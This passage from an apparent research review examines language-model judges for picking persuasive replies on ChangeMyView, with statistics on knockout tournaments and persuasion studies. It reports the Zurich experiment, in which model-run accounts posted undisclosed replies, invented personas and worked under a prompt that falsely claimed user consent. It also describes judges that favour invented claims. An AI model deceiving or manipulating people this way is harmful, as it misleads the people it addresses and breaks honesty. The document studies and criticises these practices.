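Models seem to handle general rules against bad behaviour better than a community's own requirements. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that prompted models were only moderately accurate and struggled with rules that went beyond incivility and hate speech. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 cited 87% of prohibitions at least once, compared with 77% of rules that tell users what to do and 71% of rules about format. These figures don't measure whether the model applied the rules correctly.

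ChangeMyView forbids hostility and requires users to contest the view and contribute meaningfully. *MoMoE* doesn't score models on each rule separately, so a model might have earned a high score mainly by catching insults and one-line jokes.

Identifying which rule a comment breaks is harder than detecting that it breaks one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, on both tasks. Jev identified the exact rule more often than Laya, but neither was close to perfect. Giving Jev relevant past decisions raised the rate at which it did so by 5 to 22 percentage points in three evaluations. Laya gained much less, and often detected a violation without identifying the right rule.

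People disagree about some kinds of violation more than others. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases in *The Gray Area* but only 5% of the undisputed ones, probably because whether a comment is trolling depends on what the writer intended. Moderators rarely disagreed about format, since anyone can check whether a comment is too short.

### Why agreement on removals says little about ranking

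Suppose commenter B had answered the library post, "Only an idiot would miss that publishers make libraries pay for the same e-book again and again." Another commenter, E, writes, "I respectfully disagree. Printed books still have a place in our libraries, and I hope they keep buying them."

B's reply insults the poster but gives a reason to doubt that e-books save money, which might change the poster's mind. Moderators would remove it anyway, because rule 2 applies "even if the rest of it is solid". E's reply contains no argument, but it is polite and contests the view, so it would probably stay up. A model that had learned to imitate moderators would prefer E's reply, while a good judge of persuasiveness might well prefer B's.

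If B leaves out the insult, both replies are acceptable, and the moderators' decisions no longer favour either one. Similarly, suppose ten people reply in a discussion and moderators remove two of the replies. A model that flags exactly those two agrees with the moderators 100% of the time, however it ranks the other eight, even if it puts the reply with the least substance first.

No published study seems to have compared a model's ranking of persuasive replies with a ranking by moderators.

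### Comments that editors pick as the best

Some newspapers ask moderators or journalists to highlight good comments as well as remove bad ones. The highlights are closer to a judgment of quality than the removals, because moderators pick them from comments that are all acceptable. On NUjij, the comment platform of the Dutch news site NU.nl, moderators look for "substantiated and respectful reactions that contribute to constructive discussion", as *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023) explains. A comment can meet that standard without changing anyone's mind.

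*The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) examined which comments journalists chose as "Editors' Picks". The journalists tended to choose positive, readable comments with varied vocabulary and more sentences, and they favoured commenters with many followers. Popular commenters may write better comments, or journalists may trust familiar names, much as posters on ChangeMyView seem to respond to a challenger's delta count.

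Online workers valued similar qualities when they rated how constructive ChangeMyView replies were. *Moderation in the Wild* (Falk, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary users who act as informal moderators, for instance by asking someone to clarify a claim or provide evidence. Seven to ten workers rated each of 1,000 replies. They found replies more constructive when these were long enough, suitably complex, and positive or appreciative in tone.

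Longer replies also tend to earn more deltas, but replies with a positive tone may not. When Tan and colleagues cut pairs of replies to equal length, the winning replies had fewer positive words. A question that exposes a gap in the poster's reasoning can also be very constructive even if someone else's argument earns the delta.

Editors' picks are also a flawed standard for ranking because editors choose a set of comments rather than the best one. NUjij's moderators aim for a balanced selection, so they might pass over a strong comment if they have already featured two others that make the same case. A language-model judge that scores each comment separately can't consider what has already been featured, so it would disagree with the moderators even if it rated every comment's quality exactly as they did.

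## Picking one reply out of many candidates

Someone who wants a persuasive reply can have a language model write many drafts and have a judge pick one. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of persuasion by AI, lists this among the reasons that AI systems might out-persuade people. It compares the method to having a team of speechwriters and using whichever speech seems most likely to influence the audience. The best-known attempt took place on ChangeMyView, and its targets didn't know about it.

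### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies on the forum through accounts that language models largely controlled. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge from after December 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the **generic** condition, the models received only the post. In the **personalized** condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the **community-aligned** condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments with deltas.
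3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies. In the first two conditions, these came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
4. A language-model judge compared the candidates two at a time in a single-elimination tournament, where one loss puts a candidate out.
5. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

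The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that someone later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The human baseline includes only direct replies to a post, because the forum's rules require those replies to challenge the poster's view. A reply counts as successful if anyone received a delta in the thread it started, which is a generous measure of human success. The resulting success rate is close to the 3.5% that Manzoor calculated for a challenger's whole exchange.

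The comparison with people is also less fair because more than half of the posts dropped out of the sample, and posters who had changed their minds may have been less likely to delete theirs. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the accounts received 137 deltas in total. If the three conditions were of similar size, the 478 posts account for about 70 of those deltas. The success rate on all 1,061 posts was therefore between 7% and 13%, lower than the published rates for the two best conditions but still at least twice the human baseline.

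The models could also invent experiences. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a planned prompt that banned lying about facts but let the model make up a persona and a past. One account posted about a Hispanic wife and her parents' immigration from El Salvador, all of it invented. Willison points out that debaters, human or machine, who may invent personal stories could do better than those who stick to the truth.

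### Consent and what became of the paper

The researchers did not ask the posters or the moderators for permission. They told the moderators what they had done only in March 2025. The moderators informed the forum's users on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which listed some of the identities the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission if asked.

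According to the CMV Mod Team, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. Swissinfo reports that the commission received the proposal in April 2024 as one of four studies, and that only this one involved AI bots. The Decoder found that the system prompt included a false statement that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

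The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise, review how it had approved the study, and advise the researchers not to publish. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but it judged the risks minimal and had no power to stop publication. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Others disagreed strongly, including Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

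404 Media reported that Reddit was sending formal legal demands to the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that they had done so "of their own accord". The extended abstract is therefore the main account of the results.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses them for tactics such as claiming an identity or authority. These comments can't show how the rejected replies would have done, because the accounts never posted those replies.

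### Why the delta rates don't show that the judge worked

The judge chose the reply in all three conditions, so differences between them reflect how the models wrote the candidates, not whether choosing among them helped. The abstract reports no condition in which the researchers posted a randomly chosen candidate, so the 17% and 18% figures are not evidence that the judge was good at finding persuasive replies.

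The published results don't show whether the tournament raised or lowered the delta rate in the generic condition, which was 17%, or made no difference. If replies chosen without the tournament had earned deltas 12% of the time, the judge would have added five percentage points. A rate of 17% would have meant that the tournament made no difference, and a rate of 20% would have meant that the judge tended to reject the better replies.

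A random condition would have needed many more posts to settle the matter. Suppose the judge raises the delta rate from 15% to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 0.02² ≈ 5,300

posts in each group. (The 7.84 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance.) The Zurich researchers had 478 in total, so they could have detected only a large effect.

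### How often a tournament finds the best reply

A single-elimination tournament with 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons, because each one removes a candidate and 15 have to go. They fall into four rounds of eight, four, two and one. The best reply has to win four times in a row. If it wins each match with probability *p*, and the matches are independent, then

P(best reply wins the tournament) = *p*⁴

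GPT-5.4 mini picked the reply that had earned the delta in 57% of ChangeMyView pairs. If the best of 16 candidates wins each match of a single-elimination tournament with probability 0.57, it wins all four rounds 0.57⁴ = 10.6% of the time. A random choice would pick it 6.3% of the time, so the tournament's 15 comparisons raise its chances by only about four percentage points. If it won each match with probability 0.80, it would win the tournament 41% of the time, so even a much better judge would usually pick a different reply.

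The real figure could be higher, because the matches are probably not independent. If a feature of the best reply leads the judge to pick it in one round, the same feature will tend to help it in every round. Suppose the best reply wins each match with probability 0.77 on half the posts and 0.37 on the other half, so the average is still 0.57. It then wins 35% of the tournaments on the first half and 2% on the second, or about 19% overall.

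Finding the very best reply is also a stricter goal than most users have, since the second best may be nearly as good. To see how much a tournament improves the typical choice, suppose that the candidates' true persuasiveness and the judge's impressions of it both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r*. The judge's accuracy on random pairs is then

pair accuracy = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 between the judge's scores and persuasiveness. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge picks the reply it scores highest out of 16 candidates, that reply will on average be 0.22 × 1.77 = 0.39 standard deviations more persuasive than a random candidate, which puts it above about 65% of them.

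The more the 16 drafts differ in persuasiveness, the more a judge can add by picking one. If their chances of earning a delta average 15% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the draft this judge picks has a chance about 1.2 points above the average. A judge with 65% accuracy would add 2.4 points, and one with 80% accuracy would add 4.3.

Position bias can strongly affect who wins a knockout tournament. The Llama model that Labruna and colleagues tested would pick the second of two equally good replies about 76% of the time. Suppose a program lists 16 equally good candidates and always shows the judge the earlier one first. The last candidate on the list is then shown second in all four rounds and wins the tournament 33% of the time (0.76⁴), while the first candidate wins 0.3% of the time. Randomizing the order would give all the candidates the same chance. The Zurich researchers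 don't say in their abstract how they ordered the replies.

### Round robins and fitted scores

A round robin compares every candidate with every other and picks the one with the most wins. With 16 candidates, this takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons, eight times as many as a knockout. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it takes 240. Unlike in a knockout, one unlucky verdict doesn't eliminate a good reply.

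The table shows how often each format would select the best reply, assuming that this reply has the same chance of beating each of the other 15 candidates, that those 15 are equally good, and that every verdict is independent. The round-robin figures are approximate.

| Chance that the best reply wins a match | Knockout (15 comparisons) | Round robin (120 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
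| 57% | 11% | 15% |
| 65% | 18% | 31% |
| 80% | 41% | 76% |

The gain comes entirely from averaging out random errors. If the judge always ranks the replies in the same order, its top-ranked reply wins in either format and the 105 extra comparisons change nothing. Most judges' errors are partly random. Since many judges repeat their verdicts on identical prompts, a round robin would probably help less than the table suggests.

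The other option is to fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. After a full round robin, this selects the same winner as counting wins. At the best-fitting strengths, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

wins of *i* = Σⱼ γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Everyone has faced the same field, so a candidate with more wins must have a higher strength γ.

Fitted scores are useful when candidates have been compared with different opponents. A user who can run only 60 comparisons could choose the pairs at random, and the fit would give more credit for beating a strong candidate than a weak one. The fit can also include a term for position or length. Fitting adds nothing to a knockout tournament, because the winner has never lost, so its best-fitting strength is infinite.

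### Candidates written by models

All these calculations use a pair accuracy measured on replies written by people, which may not hold for drafts written by models. The human replies in the Winning Arguments corpus differ in length, effort and knowledge, and some of those differences help a judge pick the winner. Sixteen drafts by one model to one prompt are likely to be similar in length and polish. The judge would then have to compare many close pairs, where its verdict more often depends on the order of the texts.

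In the generic and personalized conditions, the Zurich judge chose among drafts from three companies' models. If it favored one model's style, it would have picked that model's drafts more often for reasons unrelated to the poster.

The evidence is old, but it suggests that prompted models are poor at measuring how persuasive such text is. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people and its Claude models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as the ethics of space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument and rated their support again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus changed people's ratings about as much as human-written ones. The researchers then tried to replace the participants with models, and reported that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments".

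Anthropic suggested that the models' scores matched human scores poorly because models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the understanding needed to judge a social effect like persuasion. Another possible reason is noise in the human scores, since only three people rated each argument and most of them changed their rating by one point or not at all. Even an excellent judge's scores would correlate poorly with averages of so few small changes. Anthropic published no figure for the correlation, and the Claude 3 models are now several generations old.

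### How OpenAI graded its ChangeMyView replies

OpenAI also built a test from the forum, but with people as the judges. According to the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), the company collected existing posts and persuasive human responses to them, and had its models write responses to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one response and graded its persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades and calculated the probability that a random model response would outscore a random human one. That probability was about 80–90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

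No original poster took part, so this tests what onlookers find persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overestimate how much a message persuades.

Linch (2026) compares OpenAI's result with the one from Zurich in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in an earlier version of OpenAI's test, while the Zurich accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. Linch thinks the gap suggests that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

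The two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared single responses, while the Zurich researchers compared their average delta rate with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Most of those users rarely earned a delta, so a rate of 17% beat nearly all of them.

The Zurich result looks quite different when converted to OpenAI's measure. Take one random reply from the generic condition and one from the human baseline:

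- Only the model's reply earns a delta in 0.168 × 0.973 = 16% of cases.
- Only the human reply earns one in 0.832 × 0.027 = 2% of cases.
- The other 81% are ties, nearly all because neither reply earns one.

If each tie counts as half a win, the model's reply beats the human one 57% of the time. This means that 98 and 78 can't be compared, but not that the accounts did worse than OpenAI's models, because deltas are too rare for the 57% to get much higher.

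OpenAI no longer uses persuasion tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may still run the ChangeMyView test internally.

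The scores from 2024 and early 2025 are out of date as measures of how well models persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did. Expert humans matched the AI only after coaching, and only when the AI had to write at human speed and length. But the experiments did not test whether models can recognise a persuasive reply, and a model that can write one may not be good at recognising one.

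### Judges trained on measured changes of opinion

The best evidence that selection can work comes from a judge that learned from people who had changed their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

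The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much the other person's opinion would change. In later conversations, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in the last study, and the trained judge picked the one with the highest predicted change. Other participants talked to the same models without any selection, a comparison that the Zurich abstract lacks.

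| Models writing the replies | Extra change of opinion from selection |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, with general chat training | +2.32 points |
| Developers' own models, second study | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Developers' own models, third study | +0.80 points |
| Developers' own models, both studies combined | +0.63 points |

Selection raised the total effect of a conversation with the small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for the developers' own models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the judge less to choose from. If so, selection may add little to a strong model.

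They also think their method underestimates how much selection could help, because all the candidates for a turn came from the same prompt. Candidates that used different strategies would have varied more.

Training a model to imitate successful conversations didn't work as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the effect was only 0.26 points and not significant. The Zurich researchers' community-aligned model, which had learned from comments with deltas, did worse than the models without that training. It was also the only condition that relied on GPT-4o alone, so the training may not be the reason. Still, a record of what persuaded people may be more useful for training a model to judge replies than to write them.

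These results don't show that an ordinary prompted judge would help. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their trained judge with no selection, but didn't test an untrained one. Their participants were also paid survey-takers whose conversations averaged nine minutes, rather than people who had posted an opinion for others to attack.

Selection led the Llama models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the study's prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal and applies here, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the judge must also have been selecting for something else.

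### Selecting harder magnifies the judge's preferences

A slight preference that hardly matters in one comparison can decide a tournament. Suppose each draft reply to the library post has an even chance of repeating the poster's own words about shelves and money. Suppose also that the judge picks a draft that repeats them over one that doesn't 70% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random. If a share *s* of the drafts in one round repeat the poster's words, the share in the next round is

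*s*² + 2 × 0.7 × *s*(1 − *s*)

The first term covers matches in which both drafts repeat the words, and the second covers matches in which only one does.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the winner repeats the poster's words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 32 | 90% |

Chen and colleagues found that real posters tend to favour new vocabulary. If the drafts differed in nothing else, each extra round would make the selected reply slightly less likely to earn a delta, and a random draft would be the better choice.

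Choosing from more drafts can still improve the reply, because a judge usually responds to quality as well. Suppose its score is the sum of a reply's persuasiveness and a bonus for some unrelated style, and the two vary equally across drafts. The best-scoring of 16 drafts will then be about 1.25 standard deviations above average in both. That makes it better than the average draft unless the style puts posters off more than the extra persuasiveness helps.

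Rare features that the judge favours are a greater danger. Suppose one draft in 50 contains an invented statistic about licence fees, and the judge always picks a draft that contains it. A user who posts a single draft without using the judge will post the statistic 2% of the time. If the judge picks from 16 candidates, this rises to 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶), and with 100 candidates it rises to 87%. A test on ordinary pairs would probably miss this problem, because few pairs would include such a draft.

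Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of accurate claims fell slightly, by 2.22 percentage points, when their judge selected the Llama models' replies. The judge had learned to predict changes of opinion, a goal that does not reward accuracy.

It is less clear whether false claims are more persuasive. In Anthropic's study, the most persuasive of four prompts allowed the model to make up facts and sources. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. They think inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims. A user who doesn't want to post false claims would therefore have to check the candidates for accuracy before the judge chooses among them.

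The same reasoning applies to the invented personas in the Zurich experiment. The planned prompt allowed the models to make up a persona but didn't require it, so perhaps only some drafts included one. If the judge tended to pick drafts with personal stories, the tournament would have made such stories much more common among the posted replies than among the drafts. Comparing the posted replies with the losing drafts would show whether this happened.
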